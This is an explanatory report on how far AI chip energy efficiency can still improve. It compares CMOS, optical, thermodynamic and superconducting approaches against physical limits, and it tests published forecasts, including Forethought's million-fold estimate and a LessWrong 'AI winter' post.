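Manufacturing adds errors that averaging cannot remove, because a resistor with slightly the wrong conductance gives the same wrong result every time. *ASSERT* (2026) examines how such errors affect diffusion models, which create images by removing noise from a random pattern in many steps. Because the model uses the same faulty weights at each step, the errors can spread from one step to the next. The paper compensates by adjusting how much fresh randomness the model adds at each step. It also cites an earlier compute-in-memory design that was over 100 times as energy-efficient as NVIDIA's RTX 3090. That is a gaming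 card from 2020, so the advantage over a current data-centre chip would be smaller.

### Multiplying with light

An optical computer multiplies by sending a beam of brightness x through a filter that transmits a fraction w, so the beam comes out with brightness wx. A lens can gather hundreds of these beams onto one detector, which measures their sum. Optical chips do the same with light in narrow channels. The multiplication charges no wires, so it avoids the wire energy that Ho and colleagues include in their ceiling for CMOS.

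Light has its own source of noise because it arrives as separate photons. If a detector receives N photons on average, the actual number typically varies by √N, so the relative error is 1/√N. Limiting the error to 1 in 256, roughly 8-bit precision, requires about 65,000 photons for the whole sum. If the sum has 1,000 products, each needs only about 65 photons, or 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules of green light.

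At lower precision, each product can use less than one photon. In 2022 Tianyu Wang and colleagues at Cornell University built an optical network that showed images of handwritten digits on a display and dimmed each pixel with a liquid-crystal filter. The network classified 99% of the digits correctly with about 3.1 detected photons per multiplication, and about 90% with about 0.66. At 0.66 photons per pixel, a sum over 784 pixels uses about 520 photons. That count varies by about 4%, which is imprecise but adequate for telling digits apart.

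The light in that second test carried 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per multiplication, less than a millionth of what the H100 uses. But this figure counts only the light that reached the detector, and excludes the energy used by the display, the filter's electronics, the detector's amplifier and the digital computer that did the non-linear steps. The experiment showed how little light the arithmetic needs, but didn't measure the efficiency of a whole machine.

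Results for complete processors are much less dramatic. In 2025 Lightmatter described in *Nature* a photonic processor that ran standard image and language models. It performed 65.5 trillion operations per second, in a 16-bit format in which blocks of numbers share one exponent, using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. That is about 0.8 × 10¹² operations per joule, compared with the H100's 1.4 × 10¹² at 16 bits. The comparison is approximate because the formats differ, and it is between an early prototype and a mature product. Light accounted for only 2% of the power, so better converters and control electronics would reduce the total much more than using fewer photons would.

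Photons are difficult to store, as Perkowitz notes, so weights and intermediate results stay in electronic memory, and the computer has to convert them to light and back. Optical parts are also large. The infrared light normally used has a wavelength of about 450 nanometres inside silicon, and a channel cannot be much narrower than that, while neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart. Photon noise and the size of optical parts are mechanism limits, but the energy used by lasers, detectors and converters is mostly an engineering limit.

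### Computing with thermal noise

Conventional chips use enough energy per bit to overwhelm thermal noise, while a thermodynamic computer uses that noise for part of its computation. In Live Science's *'Thermodynamic computer' can mimic AI neural networks*, the physicist Stephen Whitelam compares conventional computing to an ocean liner that ploughs through the waves, and thermodynamic computing to a surfer who uses them.

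The simplest example is a circuit whose energy is ½ax² when its voltage is x. Thermal noise makes the voltage fluctuate with variance kT/a, so measuring the variance gives 1/a, which is in effect a division. If many such circuits influence one another, their joint fluctuations give the inverse of a matrix, a calculation that takes a digital computer many steps. The accuracy of the answer depends on the number of measurements. Estimating a variance to within 1% takes about 20,000 independent samples, or 20 milliseconds at one sample per microsecond.

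The start-up Normal Computing described a working board of this type in 2025, with eight coupled circuits. The designers had to inject artificial noise, probably because natural noise is tiny in components of that size, about 2 microvolts on a one-nanofarad capacitor. The board therefore tested the method of calculation but not how much energy it would use at the thermal scale. The company has since designed a chip, CN101, which ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) presents as part of a British research programme. According to Tom's Hardware's *World's first thermodynamic computing chip reaches tape out*, the company aims for up to 1,000 times better energy efficiency on particular workloads.

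*Generative thermodynamic computing* (Whitelam, 2025; published in *Physical Review Letters* in January 2026) proposes a thermodynamic computer that generates images. Each unit drifts towards lower energy while thermal noise pushes it at random. Training starts with an image on the display units, lets noise gradually destroy it, and adjusts the connections to make the reverse of each change as likely as possible. Once trained, the computer starts from noise and drifts towards something like an image. Whitelam also proves that this training minimizes the heat the computer gives off while it reverses those changes.

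The demonstration was a digital simulation with 784 display units, 512 hidden units and about 530,000 connections. It learned from three handwritten digits. Some of its outputs were new variations on those digits, and others were hard to interpret. Whitelam's laboratory, the Molecular Foundry (2026), reports that thermodynamic neurons in related simulations classified 93% of handwritten digits correctly. A digital network with a single layer of weights does about as well.

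*Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates that a thermodynamic computer would use more than ten million times less energy than a digital one for tasks such as classifying images of digits. A small digital network needs 26,432 multiply-and-add steps per image, which take 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ joules at 1 picojoule each. The thermodynamic computer would release about 10⁵ kT, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. This estimate covers only the energy inside the thermodynamic computer. If a digital system supplied the 784 pixels and read the ten outputs at 1 picojoule per conversion, that would add 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules and reduce the advantage to about 33-fold. An analog sensor could supply the images directly, but it could not supply most AI data.

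### The 10,000-fold claim

The best-known claim comes from the company Extropic and a researcher at MIT. In *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) estimate that their design could match GPUs on a simple image task with about 10,000 times less energy. Many readers learned of the figure in July 2026 from outlets such as IO+ (*New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient*, 2026).

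The design consists of units that are always either +1 or −1. Each unit repeatedly adds up the weighted values of its neighbours and becomes +1 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is proportional to that sum. At z = 0 the two values are equally likely, and at z = 2 the unit becomes +1 about 88% of the time. A digital chip would need a random-number generator and several arithmetic steps for this. Extropic uses a small transistor circuit whose output flickers between high and low, with a voltage controlling how often it is high.

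Earlier machines of this type had trouble with realistic data. A model trained on pictures of dogs and aeroplanes assigns low energy to both and high energy to everything in between, so random changes take an extremely long time to turn one into the other. This energy barrier tends to be higher in better models. Jelinčič and colleagues avoid the problem by chaining several simple models, each of which removes some of the noise from an image, so that no single model has to cross a high barrier.

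The random-bit circuit was built and measured, and its output takes about 100 nanoseconds to become independent of its earlier value. The rest of the machine was simulated on GPUs, and its energy use was calculated from physical models. The task was to generate tiny pictures of clothing in which every pixel is either black or white.

Their result for small colour photographs suggests how much of the gain might remain on harder tasks. They combined the thermodynamic model with a conventional neural network a tenth as large as the one it replaced, and total energy use fell about ten-fold. Making the thermodynamic part more efficient would not raise the saving much above ten-fold while the conventional network still does a tenth of the original work. The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use* also describes scaling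 to larger workloads as unresolved.

Extropic has since turned to language models. Its *Z1T* (2026) claims over 100 times the energy efficiency of GPUs for a family of models designed for its Z1 chip. Each random unit on the chip connects to at most 16 others, and each output in the models takes only four inputs, whereas an output in an ordinary language model may take thousands. Programmable digital chips handle the steps that Z1 cannot. The energy figures are estimates, but the claimed advantage fell from 10,000 times to 100 times as the company moved closer to work that people pay for. In July 2026, Extropic (2026) announced a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for $75 million to scale up the technology.

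None of these machines goes below the Landauer limit for information it erases. They avoid the reliability requirement of about 63 kT per switch because their algorithms tolerate, and even need, random changes. But their outputs are random samples, so a user who wants a precise answer has to average many of them.

### A superconducting bit near the limit

Superconductors carry current without resistance at low temperatures. Most superconducting logic uses Josephson junctions, thin barriers between two superconductors that let through brief pulses of a fixed size. A typical junction uses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per pulse, roughly 3,000 times less than Thornton's 28-nanometre CMOS switch. But a refrigerator has to remove that heat at about 4 kelvin, which according to Perkowitz takes hundreds of watts for every watt removed. At 500 watts, the junction uses a total of 10⁻¹⁶ joules per pulse,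 only about six times less than the CMOS switch.

In October 2026 several outlets reported a superconducting memory bit that runs at about five times the Landauer limit. Their source was *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* by Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026). The bit is a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current around a thread of magnetic field, in a niobium film 55 nanometres thick at 4.2 kelvin. Irregularities in the film create two neighbouring wells where the vortex can sit, and an electric current pushes it from one to the other.

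The heat was far too small to measure directly, so Fridman and colleagues tracked the vortex with a magnetic sensor on a fine tip, which could detect movements of less than a nanometre. When the vortex has to jump a barrier, its motion lags behind the push, and they calculated the work done in each cycle from this lag. In the best case, this work was four times the Landauer limit at that temperature.

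Pushing a vortex back and forth does not erase a bit, however. A full cycle includes two jumps, while an erasure needs at most one, and half the time needs none because the vortex is already in the right well. The figure of five times the limit comes from Fridman and colleagues' simulation of an erasure, at 150,000 operations per second. They expect about ten times the limit at up to 250 million operations per second.

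The low figure also comes from a bit that loses its state quickly. In the two wells with the lowest barriers, including the one used for the erasure simulation, the vortex jumped by itself about 7,000 times a second in one and 3,000 in the other. A bit in the first well would last about 0.14 milliseconds on average, long enough for some 20 operations at 150 kilohertz. In another pair of wells, the barrier was six times as high and the vortex would almost never jump by accident, but moving it back and forth took 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, about 750 times the limit.

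The next table adds refrigeration. At 4.2 kelvin the Landauer limit is 4.0 × 10⁻²³ joules. An ideal refrigerator multiplies the total energy by 300/4.2, or 71 (75 at exactly 4 kelvin). The last column again assumes that removing each watt of heat takes 500 watts of electricity.

| Operation | Energy in the device (joules) | With ideal refrigeration | With real refrigeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, simulated at 150 kilohertz | 2.0 × 10⁻²² | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
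| Operation at up to 250 megahertz, expected | 4.0 × 10⁻²² | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Full cycle of the stable bit, measured | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

With an ideal refrigerator, the simulated erasure takes five times the room-temperature limit, because ideal cooling saves no energy overall. With a real one, it takes about 35 times the limit. The stable bit needs much more energy. By Fridman and colleagues' reasoning, an erasure takes about a quarter of the energy of a full cycle, so erasing the stable bit with real refrigeration would take 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, about the same as the 1,000 kT that Jun and colleagues gave for the lowest switching energies in chips in 2014.

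Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, points out that refrigeration considerably reduces the vortex bit's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. If refrigeration takes 500 watts for each watt of heat removed, the advantage falls to 2,000-fold, before counting the electronics that move the vortex and read its position. JNS's *Israeli research could pave way for more energy-efficient computing* notes that the study does not demonstrate a practical memory chip. The bit's most likely use is in quantum computers, which already have to be cold.

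Superconducting computers badly need superconducting memory. Infobae's *El MIT desarrolla un dispositivo superconductor que promete acelerar a las computadoras* (2026) describes a memory device from MIT in which two magnetic layers surround a superconducting film. The film conducts without resistance when the magnets point in opposite directions and has resistance when they point the same way, and it keeps its state without power. The team rewrote one device without disturbing its neighbour, which any memory must allow, but an H100 stores 6.4 × 10¹¹ bits. Size is another obstacle. A vortex memory cell that Golod and colleagues demonstrated in 2023 measured one micrometre on each side, about 48 times the area of TSMC's smallest on-chip memory cell. At that size, the H100's 80 gigabytes would cover 0.64 square metres.

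### Checks on efficiency claims

A claim about a device says little about a system until one knows how much of the system's energy the device uses. If a part accounts for a fraction f of the energy and becomes s times as efficient, the whole system improves by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

In NVIDIA's Blackwell server, the AI chips account for about 1,000 of every 1,800 watts. Making them 10,000 times as efficient, with everything else unchanged, would cut the server's energy use by little more than half. An efficiency claim about new hardware should therefore include the energy used by the lasers, converters, refrigerators and companion chips it needs.

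Simulated savings tend to shrink when someone builds the machine, as energy recovery did in Vaire's first chip. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) claims a theoretical saving of about ten million times and concludes that "The remaining work is engineering." It also reports an engineering limit, a signal in the design that was 2,600 times too weak until a small digital network corrected it.

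A claimed energy saving depends on the comparison as much as on the new hardware. *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that a start-up's image generator could use a thousandth of the energy of methods based on stable diffusion. The two systems differ in method as well as hardware, so some of the saving may come from using a smaller or simpler model. A fair test would compare the new system with a current GPU running the best available model of equal quality at a suitable precision.

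| Claimed saving | Technology | What exists | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000,000-fold (*Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent*) | Thermodynamic | Simulation | Handwritten digits |
| 1,000,000-fold (Amir) | Superconducting | Measured vortex, simulated erasure | Changing one bit |
| 10,000-fold (Jelinčič and colleagues) | Thermodynamic | Measured random-bit circuit, simulated computer | Tiny black-and-white images |
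| Up to 1,000-fold (Tom's Hardware) | Thermodynamic | Finished chip design | Selected workloads |
| Over 100-fold (Extropic) | Thermodynamic with digital chips | Trained models, estimated energy | Sparse language models |

The larger savings in the table are for the smaller tasks. Specialized hardware can still be worth building for one task if enough people need it, as AI chips have shown. The electrical engineer Kerem Çamsarı's group built a probabilistic computer with a million random units. In UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits*, he asks only whether such machines can beat conventional ones in cost and speed on the tasks that suit them. For language models, a new machine would also have to hold billions of weights, handle the long conversations that fill today's memory, and adapt when developers change their models' design.

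## Turn the remaining distance into years and money

Room of 200 means that CMOS chips could become 200 times as efficient. Estimating how long that would take requires a rate of improvement, and the published rates differ enough to change some of the estimates by decades.

### How fast efficiency has improved

In 2010 the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues found that the number of computations per joule had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s, a trend known as Koomey's law. Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD later found that since 2000 each doubling had taken about 2.6 years. At the slower rate, efficiency improves about 14-fold in a decade, compared with about 76-fold at the earlier rate.

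Epoch AI found in 2024 that the efficiency of AI chips at 16 bits was rising 40% a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) repeats that figure but also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years. These are inconsistent, because growth of 40% a year doubles efficiency in 2.1 years, and a doubling time of 2.7 years means growth of 29% a year. Over 20 years, growth of 40% a year would multiply efficiency by 840, far past the estimated CMOS ceiling, while doubling every 2.7 years would multiply it by only 170.

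The slower rate has better support. In Epoch AI's own example, NVIDIA's B200 (2024) does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 (2020), which implies a doubling every 2.5 years. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years over a 15-year period for GPUs doing 32-bit arithmetic.

At 16 bits, the latest chips have improved more slowly than that. Rubin (2026) is at most 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 (2022), so at that pace efficiency would take at least six years to double. At 8 bits, Rubin is 2.7 to 3.4 times as efficient, which is a doubling every 2.3 to 2.8 years.

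Performance per dollar has recently grown faster, although Dettmers claims that chips have stopped improving on this measure. Epoch AI estimates that it grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, a rate that doubles it every 1.7 years. But growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The 49% estimate is uncertain because it depends on one change of chip generation, and Epoch AI gives a range of 36% to 66%. Since the early 2010s, the doubling time has averaged about 2.5 years.

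### From room to years

The number of doublings in a factor is its base-2 logarithm, so

years = doubling time × log₂(room)

The H100 is a factor of 207 below the CMOS ceiling, or 7.7 doublings. At 2.7 years per doubling, closing that gap would take 21 years, from 2023 to about 2044. Rubin's 8-bit arithmetic is roughly six and a half orders of magnitude short of the ten-erasure minimum, or about 22 doublings. At the same rate, closing that gap would take 58 years, from 2026 to about 2084.

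| Rate | Doubling time (years) | Years to the CMOS ceiling | Years to the ten-erasure minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koomey's law before 2000 | 1.6 | 12 | 35 |
| 40% a year | 2.1 | 16 | 45 |
| GPUs at 32 bits | 2.7 | 21 | 58 |
| Epoch AI's 2023 analysis | 3.0 | 23 | 65 |

The time remaining depends on the logarithm of the ceiling, so uncertainty about the ceiling has a limited effect on the date. Ho and colleagues' range of roughly 40- to 1,000-fold corresponds to 14 to 27 years if efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, so a 25-fold uncertainty about the ceiling moves the date by only 13 years. If 16-bit efficiency keeps doubling only every six years, however, reaching a ceiling of about 200-fold, which is within that range, takes 46 years.

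The 58-year figure is less certain than the 21-year one because CMOS would reach its ceiling about a third of the way through that period. The rest of the improvement would have to come from another kind of device, and nobody has measured a rate of improvement for one. The one encouraging precedent is that Koomey's original trend continued while computers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits.

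Useful work can also grow faster than peak efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Its measure of agent capacity includes memory and the links between chips. Improving those could keep raising output after arithmetic reaches its limit, until the multipliers are in constant use.

The greatest risk of delay is that past improvement came partly from changes that engineers cannot make again.

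### Where the gains came from

Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, has broken down the progress of the company's chips into separate factors. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) explains a 1,000-fold increase in single-chip speed over ten years. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the account to about 5,000-fold over twelve years, ending with the B200.

| Source of the gain | Ten years | Twelve years |
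|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 16 | 32 |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Two dies in one package | none | 2 |
| All factors multiplied | 1,000 | 4,800 |

Energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold over the twelve years, less than speed did, because the chips' power draw also rose about fourfold. The second die adds speed but not efficiency, so the other factors should multiply to about 1,250. They multiply to 2,400, which suggests that Dally's breakdown is accurate only to within a factor of about two.

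The gain from instructions comes from doing more arithmetic with each one. Before a GPU does any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. Dally puts the energy for this overhead at 30 picojoules, using figures for a 45-nanometre process. A 16-bit multiply-and-add, which counts as two operations, takes 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is 95% of the total. In 2017 NVIDIA introduced an instruction that multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices and adds the result to a third. Its 128 operations take 110 picojoules, and the overhead is still 30, or about 21% of the total. The energy per operation, including overhead, falls from 16 picojoules to 1.1.

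A 1,250-fold gain in twelve years is a doubling every 14 months, much faster than any rate in the earlier table. The difference comes mainly from comparing 32-bit arithmetic at the start with sparse 4-bit arithmetic at the end. Without the gains from lower precision, sparsity and the second die, the remaining factors multiply to a 37.5-fold gain, or a doubling every 2.3 years. That is close to the rates other researchers measured at a fixed precision. Smaller transistors alone doubled efficiency only about every 7.6 years.

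### Gains that engineers cannot repeat

Better instructions can save little more energy. Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, puts instruction overhead at about 11% in current GPUs, so eliminating it would reduce energy use by only about a tenth.

Sparsity could yield larger gains if models still worked with more than half their weights set to zero. But zeros in irregular positions disrupt the steady flow of numbers through the multipliers. Dally says he published many ideas for handling irregular zeros that turned out to be bad. The method that worked forces the zeros into a fixed pattern, and NVIDIA's GPUs have used it since 2020.

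Precision was the largest single factor, and it has the clearest limit. NVIDIA's chips went from 32 bits to 16, 8 and then 4, which leaves only two more halvings, to 2 bits and then 1. By the square rule, these would reduce the energy of multiplication 16-fold. But going from 8 bits to 4 only doubled the speed of NVIDIA's chips. If the next two halvings each double it again, the total gain is fourfold. At one doubling every 2.7 years, the 16-fold gain would equal about eleven years of progress, and the fourfold gain about five.

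One reason to expect the smaller gain is that the multiplier shrinks faster than the circuits around it. Multiplying two 1-bit numbers takes one gate, but the sum of 4,096 such products still needs 13 bits. Low-precision formats also store extra information. In NVIDIA's 4-bit format, every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes 4.5 bits. With the same scale factor, a 2-bit number would take 2.5 bits, so switching from 4-bit to 2-bit numbers would cut memory traffic by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2.

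Accuracy is the other obstacle, because a 2-bit number can have only four values. NVIDIA made 4-bit numbers usable partly by choosing their range carefully. Most of a model's weights are close to zero and a few are much larger. If the range covers the largest weights, most of the format's 16 values fall where there are hardly any weights. Cutting off the extremes introduces large errors in a few weights but represents the rest more finely. According to Dally, choosing the best cut-off makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6. Such methods can help at lower precision too, but the gain from replacing a badly chosen range with the best one is available only once.

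Epoch AI concludes that common formats have "little or no room to shrink further". Dally disagrees, saying that formats can go well below 4 bits and that arithmetic coding, a compression method, can store some values in less than one bit on average. Compression would help most with memory and wiring, since a chip normally must unpack the numbers before multiplying them. Dally could not discuss NVIDIA's unreleased chips, so he may know of methods that Epoch AI does not. He also acknowledged that the step after 4 bits would be harder, and even if he is right, lowering precision cannot produce another 32-fold gain in arithmetic.

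In 2024 Dally expected better sparsity, number formats and data movement to improve efficiency about tenfold in total. That would be enough for efficiency to keep doubling every 2.7 years for about nine years.

### What the next transistors offer

When those gains run out, progress will depend more on the transistors and wires themselves. In the 2022 industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, gate spacing falls from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037 and the supply voltage from about 0.7 volts to 0.6, while wire capacitance per metre stays the same. If wires shorten along with gate spacing, their energy falls by a factor of

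(48/38) × (0.7/0.6)² ≈ 1.7

Doubling every 2.7 years for fifteen years would require a 47-fold gain. Most of the difference would have to come from switching fewer transistors and wires per operation. Even if designers removed all of the H100's roughly tenfold transistor overhead and energy fell in proportion, the total gain by 2037 would be about 17-fold. The roadmap's values for 2037 are also the most pessimistic in the CMOS model, so reaching the 200-fold ceiling by 2044 would require progress well beyond what the industry expected in 2022.

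Announcements for individual manufacturing processes suggest a similar pace. In 2025 TSMC said that its A14 process, planned for 2028, would use up to 30% less power than its 2-nanometre process at the same speed. The 2-nanometre process entered mass production in late 2025. A gain of that size every three years would double efficiency in about six years, slightly faster than in Dally's accounting.

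Asterisk reports that stacked CMOS, which puts transistors in layers, could double the number of transistors in a given area, and that Intel was aiming for a tenfold increase by 2030. But a second layer uses power too, so stacking saves energy only where it shortens the wires.

Each generation also costs more to develop. A leading chip factory cost $1 billion to $2 billion in the mid-1990s, and in 2024 TSMC planned to spend more than $65 billion on three factories in Arizona. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Designing a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years, according to the summary of Dally's lecture.

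Asterisk cites estimates that the cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has risen since. Buyers of AI chips hardly noticed, because better designs let each transistor do more useful work. If those design gains run out, a rising cost per transistor would slow the growth of performance per dollar.

For now, buyers spend enough on chips to fund the investment. By Epoch AI's figures, they spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, up from less than $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Better performance per dollar accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and higher spending for the remaining factor of about 1.7. If spending levelled off, the computing power sold would grow much more slowly, and chipmakers would have less money to develop the next generation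 of chips.

### Why efficiency mattered less than price

An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023. Ho and colleagues calculate that running it at 700 watts for five years, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, uses about $3,000 of electricity. Halving the chip's power at the same speed would therefore save its owner $1,500, while doubling its speed at the same price would save the $30,000 needed to buy a second H100.

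These prices encourage designers to give up efficiency for speed. With half its inputs zero, a small test chip that NVIDIA's researchers built in a 5-nanometre process achieved 95.6 × 10¹² 4-bit operations per joule, five to six times Rubin's efficiency. It did so at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its range, where it presumably runs at its slowest clock speed, less than a tenth of its fastest. The figure excludes main memory and most of a complete GPU, but it shows that H100-generation technology could do arithmetic far more efficiently at a lower speed, though buyers would have needed many more chips to get the same output.

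In the long run, energy also limits how cheap computing can become. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules. Even if chips were free, that would be enough for only about 10²² 16-bit FLOPs at the estimated CMOS ceiling. An H100 running at full speed for five years does about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per dollar, counting the chip and its electricity. FLOPs per dollar could therefore grow about 2,200-fold, which would take 19 years at the recent rate of 49% a year or 28 years at the longer-run rate. If energy efficiency stopped improving now, free chips would make computing only 11 times cheaper.

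### What changes when power is scarce

The $3,000 figure covers only the chip's own electricity. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, GPUs use about 40% of a data centre's power, so an H100's share of the whole site's electricity costs about $7,700 over five years. The purchase price also leaves out servers, networks and buildings. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, still finds energy costs small compared with hardware costs.

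In 2026 the problem is getting enough power at a site, whatever the price of electricity. Ostrovsky describes grid connections as a bottleneck that has pushed AI companies to generate their own electricity, usually from natural gas. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* gives waits of two to four years for large transformers and nearly seven years for gas turbines. Local opposition adds to the delays. Gillin's *The hard physics and complex economics of AI's insatiable hunger for power* (2026) cites a survey in which three-quarters of Americans opposed new data centres in their communities.

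A power shortage makes efficiency worth far more than the savings on electricity. A 100-megawatt site can power about 57,000 H100s, which would cost $1.7 billion at the 2023 price. Its electricity costs about $88 million a year, so if the owner could freely buy more power, doubling the site's efficiency would save at most $44 million a year. But when the site cannot get more power, doubling its efficiency doubles the computing it can sell, which would otherwise require a second site and possibly years of waiting.

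The power shortage is an engineering and economic limit, and companies have found ways around it. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days. Ostrovsky expects that companies that can afford chips will usually be able to afford power. According to Epoch AI, the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. Chip efficiency has grown only 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year, so the largest sites have gained more computing from extra power than from better chips.

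## Test the published arguments

Published estimates of how far AI hardware can still improve range from almost nothing to a millionfold. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things, or from treating a limit on one mechanism as a law of nature. Readers can therefore test each of the best-known arguments by asking what it measures, which kind of limit it uses, and whether its conclusion follows.

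### Forethought's million-fold

Forethought measures operations per joule and relies on two kinds of limit. Its hundred-fold figure for current technology is the 200-fold CMOS estimate of Ho and colleagues, rounded to an order of magnitude, so it is a mechanism limit. Its million-fold figure combines a physical law, the Landauer limit, with the assumption that an 8-bit FLOP erases ten bits. That gives a maximum of about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J. Forethought puts current chips at about 10¹³ FLOP/J, so efficiency could improve by a factor of at most about 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

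Forethought's main text doesn't specify the bit precision of its 10¹³ efficiency figure. When the note appeared in March 2025, neither the H100 nor the B200 came close to that figure with dense 8-bit numbers, and the B200 did so only with 4-bit numbers or at its sparse 8-bit speed. With dense 8-bit numbers, the room for improvement was a factor of 8 million for the B200 and 12 million for the H100, so Forethought underestimated it by a factor of about three or four. That hardly matters in an estimate this rough, and Rubin's 8-bit efficiency has since come close to 10¹³.

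The estimate's omissions matter much more. The next table starts from the same 10¹³ FLOP/J and shows how the maximum efficiency falls as the assumptions become more realistic. The last row counts only the energy needed to read the model's weights from memory and assumes the arithmetic uses none.

| What the calculation assumes, at 8 bits | Maximum (FLOP/J) | Room |
|---|---|---|
| Ten erasures per FLOP at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3,000,000 |
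| Ten switches per FLOP, each losing the 63 kT needed for reliability | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 40,000 |
| 120 switches per FLOP, each losing 63 kT | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 3,000 |
| The CMOS estimate, which includes short wires | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 120 |
| Weights read from today's memory and shared by 300 users | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 1.5 |

By the square rule, 120 switches is the fewest that Ho and colleagues' model allows for an 8-bit FLOP. In the last row, reading an 8-bit weight at 5 picojoules per bit takes 40 picojoules, and each read supports 600 FLOPs across 300 users. Even if the arithmetic used no energy, a machine that served users this way could be at most 1.5 times as efficient as Forethought's current chip. A million-fold gain in arithmetic efficiency would help little without a similar gain in memory or far more reuse of each number read.

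None of this contradicts Forethought's claim about physical law, because every limit below the first row of the table depends on more than physical law. A machine that recovered its energy or stored its weights next to its multipliers would escape several of these limits. But nobody has built such a machine at a useful scale, so the million-fold figure describes what physics permits and is not a basis for a forecast. Forethought also warns that progress could slow long before it reaches the limits.

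The measure suits Forethought's purpose of estimating how far AI could go if it designed and built its own hardware. The note multiplies the gain from better chips by the gain from making more of them, and it caps the number of chips at what the available energy can run. Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. Raising that share 100-fold and capturing 3,000 times as much energy with solar power on Earth would allow 300,000 times as much computing. Capturing all the Sun's output would add another nine orders of magnitude.

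At today's prices, however, eliminating an H100's energy use would cut its owner's computing costs by only about 9%. Forethought's conclusion would apply to budgets only if chips also became much cheaper to make.

### Three orders of magnitude or seven

The LessWrong post predicts an "AI winter", a period of slow progress, on energy grounds. It concludes that only three orders of magnitude remain before the Landauer limit, which seems to contradict Forethought. Both use the same physical law, but the post measures the energy of one transistor switching, while Forethought measures the energy of a whole operation.

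The post puts a switch in TSMC's 5-nanometre process at 1,175 times the Landauer limit. The H100, made in a closely related process, uses about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for an 8-bit FLOP. That is 120 million times the Landauer limit, or the energy of about 105,000 such switches. (Some of that energy goes to wires and memory, so the chip performs fewer actual switches.) Forethought allows only ten erasures for the same FLOP. The two gaps then fit together:

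1,175 × (105,000 / 10) ≈ 12 million

The first factor is the post's three orders of magnitude, and the second adds four. The total of seven matches the H100's distance from the ten-erasure minimum. A reader of the post made a similar calculation for a PlayStation 5, which is ten orders of magnitude from one erasure per FLOP. The reader attributed three of those orders to the energy per switch, six to the number of switches per FLOP and one to inefficiency.

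People still disagree about whether the number of switches can fall. The post acknowledges that designers could reduce it, because much of a chip's area goes to memory and other circuits that make the chip faster. But its prediction assumes the number is fixed, and without that assumption it doesn't follow that physics forbids further large gains. Most past gains in AI chips came from doing more useful arithmetic with each instruction and each bit, as Dally's breakdown shows.

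According to the post, chips should reach the limit in about 20 years, or 10 if wires raise the minimum. That would require the energy per switch to halve every two years. In Dally's breakdown, smaller transistors alone doubled efficiency every 7.6 years, and at that rate a 1,175-fold improvement would take nearly 80 years. Ordinary CMOS would have to stop improving much earlier, because a switch at 1,175 times the Landauer limit uses about 810 kT, only 13 times the 63 kT needed for reliability. At the same rate, that 13-fold gain would take about 28 years.

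The post's estimate of a $350,000 electricity bill for training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, is also probably several times too high. It assumes that NVIDIA's V100 does 7 teraflops at 300 watts, which is roughly the chip's speed with 64-bit numbers. Models are normally trained on that chip with 16-bit numbers, which its matrix units process more than fifteen times as fast.

### The brain as proof of room

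The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If it does more computing per joule than a chip, then physics must allow some kind of machine, though perhaps not a chip, to be as efficient as the brain. This argument requires an estimate of how much computing the brain does, but no theory of transistors.

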